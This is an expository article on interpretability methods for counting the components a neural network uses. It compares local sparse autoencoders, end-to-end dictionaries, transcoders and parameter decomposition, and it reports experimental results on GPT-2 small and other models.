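# Counting the Components a Neural Network Uses: End-to-End Dictionaries and Parameter Decomposition

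## What is counted, and why the usual count keeps growing

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its output. Most of this work begins by breaking the network into parts that a person can study one at a time. The number of parts matters in practice because it gives a rough idea of how long a full explanation of the network would be. But the number is hard to pin down, because with the most widely used method, researchers who allow for more parts generally find more. Since 2024, one line of research has instead tried to find only the parts the network needs to produce its output, which would give a different and perhaps steadier number.

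### Weights, activations and features

The networks are mostly language models, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position output a probability for every possible next token. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies a vector of numbers by one or more weight matrices and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights are fixed after training, but the vectors computed along the way, called activations, change with every token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream.

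A neuron is one entry in the inner activation vector of an MLP layer. Neurons would be the obvious parts to count, except that many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, the real units are features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for something the network represents, such as Korean text. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore represent thousands of features with 512 neurons, with some interference between them, provided that only a few are present at a time. If the hypothesis is right, we can't infer the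 number of features from the size of the network.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The standard tool for recovering features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

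The $d_i$ are $m$ directions of length one, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of direction $i$ on this input, $b$ and the $c_i$ are learned offsets, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few directions account for each vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths on each input, a variant called TopK.

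A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it approximates a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train one to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, again with a sparsity penalty. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that MLP layer and later ones. These dictionaries can be large. The PLTs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 elements each.

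In all of these methods, the researcher picks the capacity, $m$, before training starts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, therefore distinguishes the width of the dictionary from the unknown number of features. Similarly, an element of a trained dictionary, called a latent, may not match any feature of the network. Shabalin and Piotrowski's *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that in late layers a substantial share of the active latents are close copies of individual MLP neurons. The other latents vary more between training runs and have no stable counterpart in the layer they are meant to approximate.

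### How one latent becomes many

Base64 is a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer. With 512 latents, a single latent was active on all base64 text. With 4,096 there were three: one responded mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to base64 strings that decode to ordinary readable text. With 16,384 there were many more. This division of one latent into several as the SAE grows is called feature splitting. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw it again in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE with about 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, an SAE with 4 million had two, and an SAE with 34 million had eleven.

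The loss function explains much of the growth in the count. If three narrow latents replace a broad one, each can fit its own share of the activations more closely, so reconstruction error falls. The sparsity penalty need not rise, because only one of the three has to be active at a time. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this splitting from the optimality of the dictionary. The best dictionary under such a loss tends to have latents that can switch off separately, and a latent for a broad concept cannot switch off while a narrower case of it is present.

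Nothing in the training objective stops the count from growing at a natural point. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the limiting case, in which each data point becomes its own dictionary element. If a dictionary has a million latents, each pointing exactly along one of a million activation vectors, it reconstructs every vector perfectly with one active latent per input. The number of latents then equals the number of data points, whatever the network. Gao and colleagues make an equivalent point about an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent, which reconstructs everything and has no structure. No trained SAE comes near this limit, but its loss improves as it moves toward it.

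Splitting accounts for only part of the growth, because larger dictionaries also include latents for concepts that smaller ones missed. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in their two larger SAEs with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even with 34 million latents, they could find latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model can list them all. Whether a concept gets its own latent depends mostly on how often it occurs in the data. They estimate that a dictionary needs around a billion active latents to have one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

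### L0, the alive count and the supposed true number

People who speak of "the number of features" in a model may mean any of three quantities, and these behave very differently.

L0 is the average number of latents active at one token position, so it measures how many components a description needs for a single input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs with capacities from 768 to 98,304 latents on the language model GPT-2 small. Over this 128-fold increase in capacity, L0 rose by about a quarter, from 35.2 to 43.9. In a TopK dictionary, the researcher sets L0, so it is not a finding.

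The alive count is the number of latents that are active at least once over a data set. It rises with capacity. Across Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, it rose from roughly 1 million to 12 million, while L0 stayed below 300. The count also depends on the cut-off for calling a latent dead. Braun and colleagues use 500,000 tokens without activation, while Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues use 10 million. A latent that fires about once in two million tokens will usually be dead by the first rule and alive by the second. Training technique also affects the count, so a jump can result from an improved optimiser. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but only 7% died with them in an SAE of 16 million latents.

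The idea that a model has a true number of features is a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning with no size limit would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of that set. If so, the alive count should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. No one knows whether this happens for a language model, or at what dictionary size.

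*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) weights each latent by its share $p_i$ of all activation and reports $F = e^{H(p)}$, where $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ is the entropy of those shares. Ten equally active latents give $F = 10$, while one active latent and nine nearly inactive ones give a figure close to 1. In the paper's validation tests, $F$ converges as the dictionary grows, given an appropriate sparsity penalty. This improves on counting every latent equally, but the choice of penalty strength can still affect the result, and $F$ measures what the activations contain, whether or not later layers use it.

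### Do dictionaries of different sizes find the same units?

Leask and colleagues directly tested the conjecture that an ideal set of units exists. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks into smaller ones). They looked for units missing from small dictionaries and for units in large dictionaries that break into smaller ones.

The test for completeness moves single latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that was missing. If it gets worse, the latent duplicates something already there. A latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) predicts the result fairly well, so latents below 0.7 were classed as new. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new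 compared with the 768-latent SAE. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", which has no corresponding latent in the smaller SAE.

To test whether latents are atomic, they trained another SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one of the large dictionaries. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of them active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance. The meta-latents are often interpretable. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. As a check, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

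Large dictionaries combine features as well as split them, and the sparsity penalty again suggests why. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so that only one is active. This is sparser, but the three extra latents add no information.

The result has limits. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small language models, 45% of the variance remains unexplained, and the meta-SAE's capacity was also a choice, so there is no more reason to consider its pieces atomic than the latents they came from. Newer evidence also points the other way. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the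 4,096-latent SAEs have a match, at the same 0.7 similarity, in all five larger SAEs. A latent for words that begin with "a" deteriorated as capacity grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. It no longer deteriorated when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents per input as the largest ones. Much of what looks like splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active latents. This matters for the GPT-2 experiments because their L0 stayed near 40 at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew.

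Even so, under their theory the alive count depends on the dictionary's capacity, up to a size that no one has reached. A larger dictionary recovers more of the atomic features, starting with the most common, and the full list is probably enormous. The most common features stay the same as the dictionary grows, which helps anyone who wants to study them.

### Counting only what the network needs

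Braun and colleagues instead concluded from feature splitting that a local dictionary, meaning an SAE trained to reconstruct the activations of its own layer, may reflect the structure of the data set more than the network's computation, because its loss does not reward finding what later layers use. They proposed looking for functionally important features, meaning those that matter for explaining the network's behaviour on its training distribution. To find them, they trained dictionaries to preserve the network's final output rather than one layer's activations.

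A second version of the idea divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) split each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. A piece is unimportant on a given input if it can be ablated, that is, removed fully or partly, without changing the output. The remaining pieces are the ones the network uses on that input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which presents the latest form of the method, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) require that the unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, and they argue that a decomposition of this kind should not show feature splitting.

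Suppose a decomposition handled base64 text with two near-copies of one piece of a weight matrix, one for digits and one for letters. On a digit, only the first copy would count as needed, so it would have to produce the full effect by itself. Switching the second copy back on would roughly double that effect and change the output. The pair would therefore fail, because a decomposition, unlike a local dictionary, requires that an unneeded piece be harmless whether it is on, off or somewhere between.

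That is an argument about ideal decompositions, and it leaves open how large a change in the output counts as a change, and on which data. A count of used parts that deserves to be called well defined should pass these tests:

- Capacity. When the method starts with more latents or components, the number in use should level off.
- Seed. Training runs that differ only in their random starting values should agree on the number, and preferably on the parts themselves, since two runs can reach the same total with different contents.
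- Cut-off. Moderate changes in the threshold for "active", in the amount of data searched or in the tolerated error should move the number only moderately.
- Unit. The count should survive a reasonable redefinition of what one part is, for example when pieces that always act together become a single component.
- Faithfulness. The parts should reproduce how the network arrives at its output. A set of parts can match the output by some route that the network itself never takes, and its size is then a fact about the substitute.

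## Training a dictionary to preserve the model's output

Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end dictionaries in May 2024, when they trained a set of them on GPT-2 small and compared them with local dictionaries of the same starting size. An earlier method, codebook features, had also trained a sparse dictionary against a model's output, but it needed to retrain the model's weights at the same time to perform well. Braun and colleagues left the weights unchanged, which matters for counting a network's parts because those parts should belong to the original network.

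### Three losses for one kind of dictionary

All the dictionaries in the comparison are ReLU SAEs at a single point in the residual stream, and only the loss differs. Write $a^{(l)}$ for the residual-stream vector at layer $l$ and $\hat a^{(l)}$ for the dictionary's reconstruction of it, with $f_i$ again the strength of latent $i$. Let $y$ be the model's usual probabilities for the next token, and $\hat y$ its probabilities when $\hat a^{(l)}$ takes the place of $a^{(l)}$. The local loss is the usual squared error plus sparsity penalty:

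$$L_{\text{local}} = \|a^{(l)}-\hat a^{(l)}\|_2^2 + \phi\sum_i f_i$$

The end-to-end loss keeps the sparsity penalty and swaps the squared error for a KL divergence:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\sum_i f_i$$

A third loss adds the squared error at the layers that come after the dictionary, up to the last layer $L$:

$$L_{\text{e2e+later}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi\sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat a^{(k)}-a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

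The researcher chooses a sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ and $\beta_l$, which sets the weight of the later layers. The penalty $\phi$ is $\lambda$ divided by the width of the residual stream.

Each training step for a local dictionary runs text through the model up to layer $l$, encodes and decodes the vector at each position, and measures the squared difference between the original and decoded vectors. It then adds the penalty and adjusts the dictionary to lower the total. Training doesn't use the layers after $l$, so the activations can be saved and shuffled beforehand.

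A training step for an end-to-end dictionary begins the same way, but the reconstruction then replaces the original vector and the rest of the model runs on it. The model also runs on the same text without this replacement. The loss uses the KL divergence between the two outputs, which is the average, under one of the distributions, of the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. It is zero when they agree on every token. The gradient passes back through the later layers, which stay fixed, and updates only the dictionary. This loss does not compare $\hat a^{(l)}$ with $a^{(l)}$.

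The third loss uses the same two runs and also compares their residual streams at every later layer. A dictionary trained this way (a later-layer dictionary) has to keep the later activations close to what they would have been without it. Braun and colleagues still left out a penalty for reconstruction error at the dictionary's own layer, so that the dictionary could drop whatever the rest of the network doesn't use.

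Suppose an activation has a component of length 10 that no later layer uses, and a component of length 1 that decides between "he" and "she" as the next word. Omitting the long component adds 100 to the squared error but doesn't change the output, while omitting the short one adds only 1 but may reverse the prediction. If there is room for only one, a local dictionary will keep the long component and an end-to-end dictionary will keep the short one.

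Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, pushed a model's activations in random directions and recorded how much its cross-entropy changed. The length of the push predicted the change only weakly, and pushes in different directions could differ in effect by up to three orders of magnitude. Squared error doesn't capture these differences because it depends only on the length of the push.

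Reconstruction error is still a useful guide to the output. Gao and colleagues held L0 at 128, varied only the number of latents, and found that squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and cross-entropy increase. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training. Error is also an unreliable guide between layers, since some dictionaries near the end of GPT-2 small have a lower relative error than dictionaries from earlier layers but do more damage to the predictions. So within one family of dictionaries, improving a local dictionary usually improves the output too, but that doesn't mean each latent is there because the model uses it.

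### The ranking depends on what the comparison holds equal

For the main experiments, Braun and colleagues trained each dictionary on roughly 410 million tokens of web text and gave it 46,080 latents, 60 for each dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream. GPT-2 small's own cross-entropy on their evaluation text is 3.139. The table lists five of their dictionaries, all placed just before attention layer 6 (counting from zero). Its counts of alive latents use the 500,000-token cut-off.

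| Dictionary | $\lambda$ | L0 | Alive count | CE increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 4 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Local | 6 | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 3 | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end | 1.5 | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Later-layer | 50 | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

A cross-entropy increase of 0.144 lowers the model's probability for the correct next token by about 13% (as a geometric mean). To keep the increase near that level, the local dictionary needs 69.4 active latents per token and the end-to-end dictionary needs 27.5. Their numbers of alive latents are much closer, at 26,000 and 22,000. The later-layer dictionary increases cross-entropy slightly less, with 36.8 active latents per token and only 15,000 alive.

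When the two dictionaries are compared at an L0 near 40 instead, the order reverses, with 21,000 alive latents in the local dictionary and 25,000 in the end-to-end one. The end-to-end dictionary increases cross-entropy far less, by 0.099 against 0.228. Layer 2 shows the same reversal. At similar cross-entropy, the local dictionary has 41,000 alive latents and the end-to-end one has 22,000, while at an L0 of about 18 they have 18,000 and 20,000. In layer 10, the end-to-end dictionary has fewer alive latents in both comparisons, though the L0 values are only loosely matched (74.9 against 62.3).

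The sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ explains the reversal. Braun and colleagues had to raise $\lambda$ to bring the local dictionary down to 43 active latents per token, and a stronger penalty also kills latents. The end-to-end dictionary reached 40 with a weaker penalty, so more of its latents survived.

Olmo and colleagues' results agree with the second comparison. They trained dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 small and called a latent dead if it did not activate for five batches in a row. At an L0 of 32, 29% of latents were dead in the end-to-end dictionary and 43% in an ordinary TopK dictionary. At an L0 of 64, the shares were 16% and 26%. Someone who compared only the number of alive latents at a fixed L0 would conclude that end-to-end training finds more parts.

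It is better to compare dictionaries at equal cross-entropy when counting the parts a network uses, because a dictionary that reproduces less of the network's behaviour can have fewer parts. But the count then depends on how much error we accept. The end-to-end method gives 22,000 latents when cross-entropy increases by 0.144 and 25,000 when it increases by 0.099, and neither figure is more correct as the number that GPT-2 uses at layer 6.

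The advantage in L0 is better supported than the difference in alive counts. At any L0 between 50 and 300, both kinds of end-to-end dictionary increased CE by less than 45% as much as the local dictionary did. Giving the local method a larger dictionary or twice the training data did not noticeably close the gap. The plain end-to-end method also beat the local one on a second model, a one-million-parameter network trained on children's stories. The alive counts, however, rise with the dictionary's starting size and fall with a higher learning rate. The later-layer dictionary's count of 15,000 may be due in part to its optimisation as well as its loss.

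### A direction the model stores but hardly uses

If local dictionaries have latents for things the network doesn't use, it should be possible to find some of those things. Braun and colleagues looked for them by plotting the latents of a local and a later-layer dictionary on a two-dimensional map, with similar directions close together, and searching for areas where one dictionary had many latents and the other had few or none. The most lopsided area, in layer 10, held 593 local latents and 2 later-layer latents.

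The 593 have no common topic, although some make sense individually. They all point away from the first principal direction of the activations, the direction along which the activations vary most. In GPT-2 small, that variation comes mostly from the first token of every text, which has an enormous activation pointing almost exactly along this direction. Gao and colleagues measured first-token activations more than ten times as long as those at other positions in all but the earliest and last layers, and cite earlier work that explains them as resting states for attention.

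The later-layer dictionary reproduces the activation along this direction very well for the first token (a correlation of 0.996 between input and output) and badly everywhere else (0.262). Either it is missing something, or the value at other positions doesn't matter. Braun and colleagues checked by resampling. At each position $i$ after the first, they removed the component along the direction and put in the component from another position $j$ of a different text $x'$:

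$$a(x)_i \leftarrow a(x)_i - P\,a(x)_i + P\,a(x')_j$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the first principal direction. Replacing the value along this direction with one from unrelated text hardly changed the output. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 principal directions. This suggests that later layers don't rely on the exact value.

This is a clear example of information that a network carries but barely uses, and a squared-error loss makes a dictionary use latents to preserve it. However, these 593 latents explain only about 7% of the difference in counts. At similar cross-entropy, the layer 10 dictionaries have 33,000 alive latents (local) and 25,000 (later-layer). The 593 latents also aren't fully aligned with the principal direction. The resampling test shows that this one direction is unimportant, but some of the latents may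 represent useful information along others.

The clearest case of a dropped direction comes from layer 10, where the later-layer loss had the least influence. That loss would normally discourage a dictionary from dropping an unused direction, because the residual stream carries the direction forward and its absence would count as an error in the next layer. But Braun and colleagues gave the loss a weight of 0.05 in layer 10, against 2.5 in layers 2 and 6, and very few layers follow layer 10.

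Layer 6 has smaller examples, which look more like reduced feature splitting. In one area of the map, 20 later-layer latents and 31 local latents respond to the words "by" and "from". Each later-layer latent responds in a broad range of contexts, while the local ones are narrower, with separate latents for "goes by", "led by", "stop by", "Posted by", "killed by" and expressions such as "step-by-step". An area for "at" has 11 later-layer latents and 19 local ones. Two neighbouring areas for latents that predict sentence openers such as "However" and "Moreover" have a total of 22 later-layer latents and 75 local ones.

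But in an area devoted mostly to the marker between documents, the later-layer dictionary has 48 latents and the local dictionary has 2. Braun and colleagues picked these areas because the dictionaries differed there, so the counts illustrate the difference but don't measure its overall size. To compare whole dictionaries, we can take the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary, since latents produced by a split tend to point in similar directions. In layer 6 the average is 0.166 higher for the local dictionary than for the end-to-end one, but only 0.04 higher than for the later-layer one, so by this measure the later-layer dictionary is closer in crowding to the local dictionary than to the end-to-end one.

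### The right output by a different path

A dictionary trained only to preserve the model's output may fail the test of faithfulness, because any way of producing that output satisfies the training objective. For example, the vector it inserts might trigger a transformation in a later layer that the network normally uses for something else.

Braun and colleagues compared layer 6 dictionaries that increased the model's cross-entropy loss by similar amounts, and measured how much the activations at each later layer differed from the original ones. These differences were much larger with the end-to-end dictionary than with the local one at every later layer, even though the outputs were about equally good.

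Part of the explanation is that end-to-end reconstructions are too short. After the first token, a local reconstruction in layer 6 has on average 92% of the length of the original vector, while an end-to-end reconstruction has 31%. In layer 10, the end-to-end figure is only 15%. The sparsity penalty favours short reconstructions because it falls when all the strengths shrink together. A squared-error loss would penalise the lost length, but the KL term barely changes. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before each attention or MLP layer, a step called layer normalisation, so a vector at a third of its proper length gives the next layer much the same input as one at full length.

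The shrinkage still affects later layers. Each one adds its output to the residual stream at the usual size, so if the vector already there has shrunk to 31% of its length, the addition counts for about three times as much as it should relative to that vector. This changes the mixture that reaches the following layers. Length also accounts for only part of the mismatch. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end dictionaries' reconstructions matched the original activations much better, but the overall pattern stayed similar. At their own layer, both kinds of end-to-end dictionary also reconstruct the activation's direction less accurately than the local dictionary does.

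The later-layer term fixes much of this. In the later layers, the later-layer dictionary's errors are extremely close to the local dictionary's. In layer 6, its reconstructions reach 56% of the original length, and those of the first token reach 99%, compared with 11% for the plain end-to-end dictionary. Unlike the plain end-to-end dictionary, it also finds similar directions when the random seed changes.

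The extra term makes the dictionary less free to ignore information the model doesn't use, because later activations also contain such information and the dictionary must use latents to reproduce it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the term may bring in latents with less functional importance. In the layer 6 comparison, L0 rises from 27.5 to 36.8, although the smaller increase in CE loss accounts for some of that. The number of alive latents falls from 22,000 to 15,000, which one would not expect if the term simply added latents for unused information. The method also adds a setting, $\beta_l$, that affects the result, and Braun and colleagues say they did not explore other weightings.

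Of the two losses, the later-layer version is the safer basis for a count. A close match at every later layer rules out many alternatives to the network's own computation, though it doesn't prove that the dictionary follows that computation. The count then covers what is needed to reproduce the later activations as well as the output, so "used" has a broader meaning.

### Does each latent matter to the output?

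The end-to-end loss evaluates a whole reconstruction at once. It somewhat discourages individual latents from activating without improving the output, since their activations add to the penalty. But the alive count includes any latent that activates at least once in 500,000 tokens, whether or not anyone has checked its effect.

Local dictionaries can do badly on such a check. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most of the latents found with standard SAE training had no causal effect on the model's computation. One hopes that end-to-end latents do better.

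Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested whether a push along an end-to-end latent affects the output more than a push along a local one, as it should if end-to-end training selects the directions that matter most to the output. They used the layer 6 dictionaries from Braun and colleagues with an L0 of about 30. They picked a latent that was alive but inactive in the current text, added its direction to the activation at increasing strengths, and measured the KL divergence in the output. The plain end-to-end latents had the smallest effect of the three types. The later-layer latents had less effect than the local ones for small pushes, and the difference narrowed for larger ones.

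Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end directions spread more evenly through activation space, so more of them point toward regions where real activations are rare. They also warn that comparing dictionaries at equal L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end dictionaries explain more of the output at the same L0. Another reason for caution is that forcing a latent on in a text where it was inactive differs from removing it where it was active, and removal is closer to what "used" means. Still, the result makes it hard to treat every alive latent in an end-to-end dictionary as functionally important. The loss supports calling the dictionary functionally important as a whole, but not each latent in it.

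The same experiments add to the evidence on different paths. Lee and Heimersheim extended the line from an original activation through its reconstruction and measured how the output changed along it. For local dictionaries, the KL divergence rose about as fast as it did for a realistic random direction. For both end-to-end types, it stayed low at first, then rose sharply at a distance of around 50 (two real activations in this layer are on average about 82 apart). These dictionaries have learned to make large errors in directions that, up to a point, barely affect the output. The loss trains them to do this, but it also means that a modest further disturbance may change the output more than the low KL divergence suggests.

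### Training on the measure of success

Before end-to-end training, researchers used CE increase to judge dictionaries they had trained for something else. End-to-end training uses a closely related measure as the loss, which invites an objection from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that interpretability research ought to prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise directly for the best available measures of that.

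The reply justifies the goal, since a good explanation should preserve the output. But once training aims at this, a low CE increase is no longer independent evidence that the dictionary has found the network's own parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that the measure alone establishes little about a dictionary's directions. Its baselines are dictionaries with frozen decoders, whose directions are not learned from the model. They matched fully trained dictionaries on cross-entropy and produced a similar KL divergence. In a separate comparison, frozen dictionaries explained between 27% and 43% of the variance in the activations, while a trained one explained 81%.

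A dictionary's score also depends on the scale used. Gao and colleagues inserted a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 and scored the result in two ways. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the activations are replaced with zeros, but GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Replacing activations with zeros does so much damage that almost any dictionary scores well by comparison, so a tolerance based on that scale would accept a very incomplete dictionary as a full account.

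It is sensible to evaluate dictionaries on measures that the loss leaves out, such as human interpretability and, at least for the plain end-to-end dictionary, later-layer errors. Early results on interpretability were encouraging. Braun and colleagues had a language model describe about 200 latents per dictionary and had a second model use each description to predict when the latent would activate. Later-layer and local dictionaries scored about the same at similar L0. At similar CE increase, the later-layer latents scored higher than the local ones in layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference in layer 10.

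*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) tested dictionaries more widely using SAEBench, a suite of practical tasks such as removing a misleading cue from a classifier, or changing one fact about a city while leaving the others intact. Dictionaries trained end-to-end from the start had cross-entropy scores comparable to the alternatives but did notably worse on several of the tasks. There are two possible explanations, and the scores aren't enough to distinguish them. End-to-end training may do worse because it has to process tokens in their original order and so can't shuffle the activations. Karvonen also considers it possible that the end-to-end latents are closer to what the model computes but less tidy than the human concepts in the benchmark.

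A dictionary may also match the model's output well only under the conditions it was trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders end-to-end and found them less robust than weight components when evaluation used a different replacement procedure from training.

### Cheaper versions since 2024

End-to-end training is slow because every step runs the rest of the model forwards and then sends gradients back through it. On a single A100 graphics processor, Braun and colleagues needed 4 hours 45 minutes to train a local dictionary in layer 6 and 11 hours 20 minutes to train an end-to-end one. Adding the later-layer term took only a few more minutes. Across the three layers they tested, they reported that end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The gap can be much larger in bigger projects, because local training can stop the model at the layer of interest and share one set of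 saved activations among several dictionaries. Karvonen gives an example with six dictionaries in a model's middle layer, where collecting activations end-to-end could take up to 48 times as much compute.

Researchers have since looked for ways to get the benefit of end-to-end training with less compute. Olmo and colleagues kept the reconstruction loss and changed how a TopK dictionary picks its active latents. Their version still favours latents with large strengths, but also weighs each one by how much switching it off would change the model's loss, as estimated from the gradient at that layer. It did slightly less damage to the output than ordinary TopK at the same L0. Adding one of its directions to the activations also raised the probability of the tokens associated with that latent, on average by more than five times as much as with ordinary TopK. The end-to-end latents did worse than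 this in Lee and Heimersheim's test, though the two experiments measured different things.

Karvonen's own proposal is to train a local dictionary as usual and switch to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

$$L_{\text{finetune}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The training code recomputes $\alpha$ for every batch, so the two terms always contribute equally and the total stays on the scale of the original squared error. The sparsity penalty then needs little retuning. This short finish cut the CE increase by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, it matched or beat full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents per token, in about half the time. It did worse with 20. (Karvonen's end-to-end baseline includes squared error at the dictionary's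 own layer, a term that neither of the losses from Braun and colleagues contains, so the comparison is with a tamer version of their method.)

Much of the improvement seems to come from simple corrections. A rank-two update, which can change the dictionary's weight matrices in only two independent directions, captured more than half of the gain. Other small corrections, such as a low-rank linear layer after the dictionary, achieved about 60% of the gain, and combining them with finetuning added very little. Karvonen concludes that local dictionaries share an error that is easy to correct.

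If a tiny adjustment recovers much of the lost performance, then some of the local dictionary's cross-entropy disadvantage in the original comparison came from poor calibration, and the rest from a poor choice of latents. Finetuning looks like a good option for circuit analysis, since it takes so little adjustment and researchers tracing how latents affect one another want as little unexplained error as possible. It is a weaker substitute for end-to-end training from the start when the goal is to count the components a model uses. A finetuned dictionary starts with latents selected under the squared-error loss, and the mixed loss still penalizes it for leaving out unused directions, so there is little reason to expect it to drop something like the 593 latents in layer 10.

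Another approach is to adjust the model instead of the dictionary. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) insert a finished dictionary, freeze it, and add small low-rank corrections to the model's weight matrices. They train only these corrections, to match the original model's output. With 15 million tokens of training, this reduced the CE increase by 30% to 55% for a range of published dictionaries on Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

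Adaptation is also fast. It reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 on Gemma-2-2B in 12 hours, while end-to-end training took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta, end-to-end training was slower but eventually reached a lower loss than adaptation. Adaptation also works with several dictionaries at once, which normally degrades a model severely because the errors compound. With seven dictionaries in Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the cross-entropy from 7.83 to 2.78.

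The corrections change the network by making its later layers less sensitive to the dictionary's errors, including the omission of information that the original layers relied on. The CE increase, which is meant to show whether the latents suffice, falls by up to half even though the number of latents stays the same. A count based on the improved figure therefore describes the adapted model, and the original may need parts that the dictionary doesn't have.

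## Splitting the weights and choosing parts by attribution

The latents of an end-to-end dictionary belong to a second network, whose output replaces the original network's activations at one point. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., January 2025) proposed dividing up the original network's weights instead. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the weights as a sum of components and trains these so that the network needs only a few on any one input. APD works only on toy networks, and newer methods have replaced it, but they keep its basic idea of what a component is.

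### Why divide the weights

A network's weights carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. Dictionaries at two neighbouring layers show which latents are active at each layer, but not how the first set produces the second. Dictionary training does nothing to make the connections between the two sets sparse, and the number of connections grows with the size of the dictionaries.

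Braun and colleagues illustrate the difference with a layer that only applies a linear map to a $d$-dimensional space. A transcoder's latents can keep splitting, whereas a decomposition of the weights can describe the layer with a single $d$-dimensional component. They argue that extra components would bring no benefit because the components must still sum to the original matrix. They also expect a limit on the number of components, since theoretical work on superposition suggests that a network can't have more mechanisms than weights. That limit is very high for a language model, but it doesn't rise with the amount of data.

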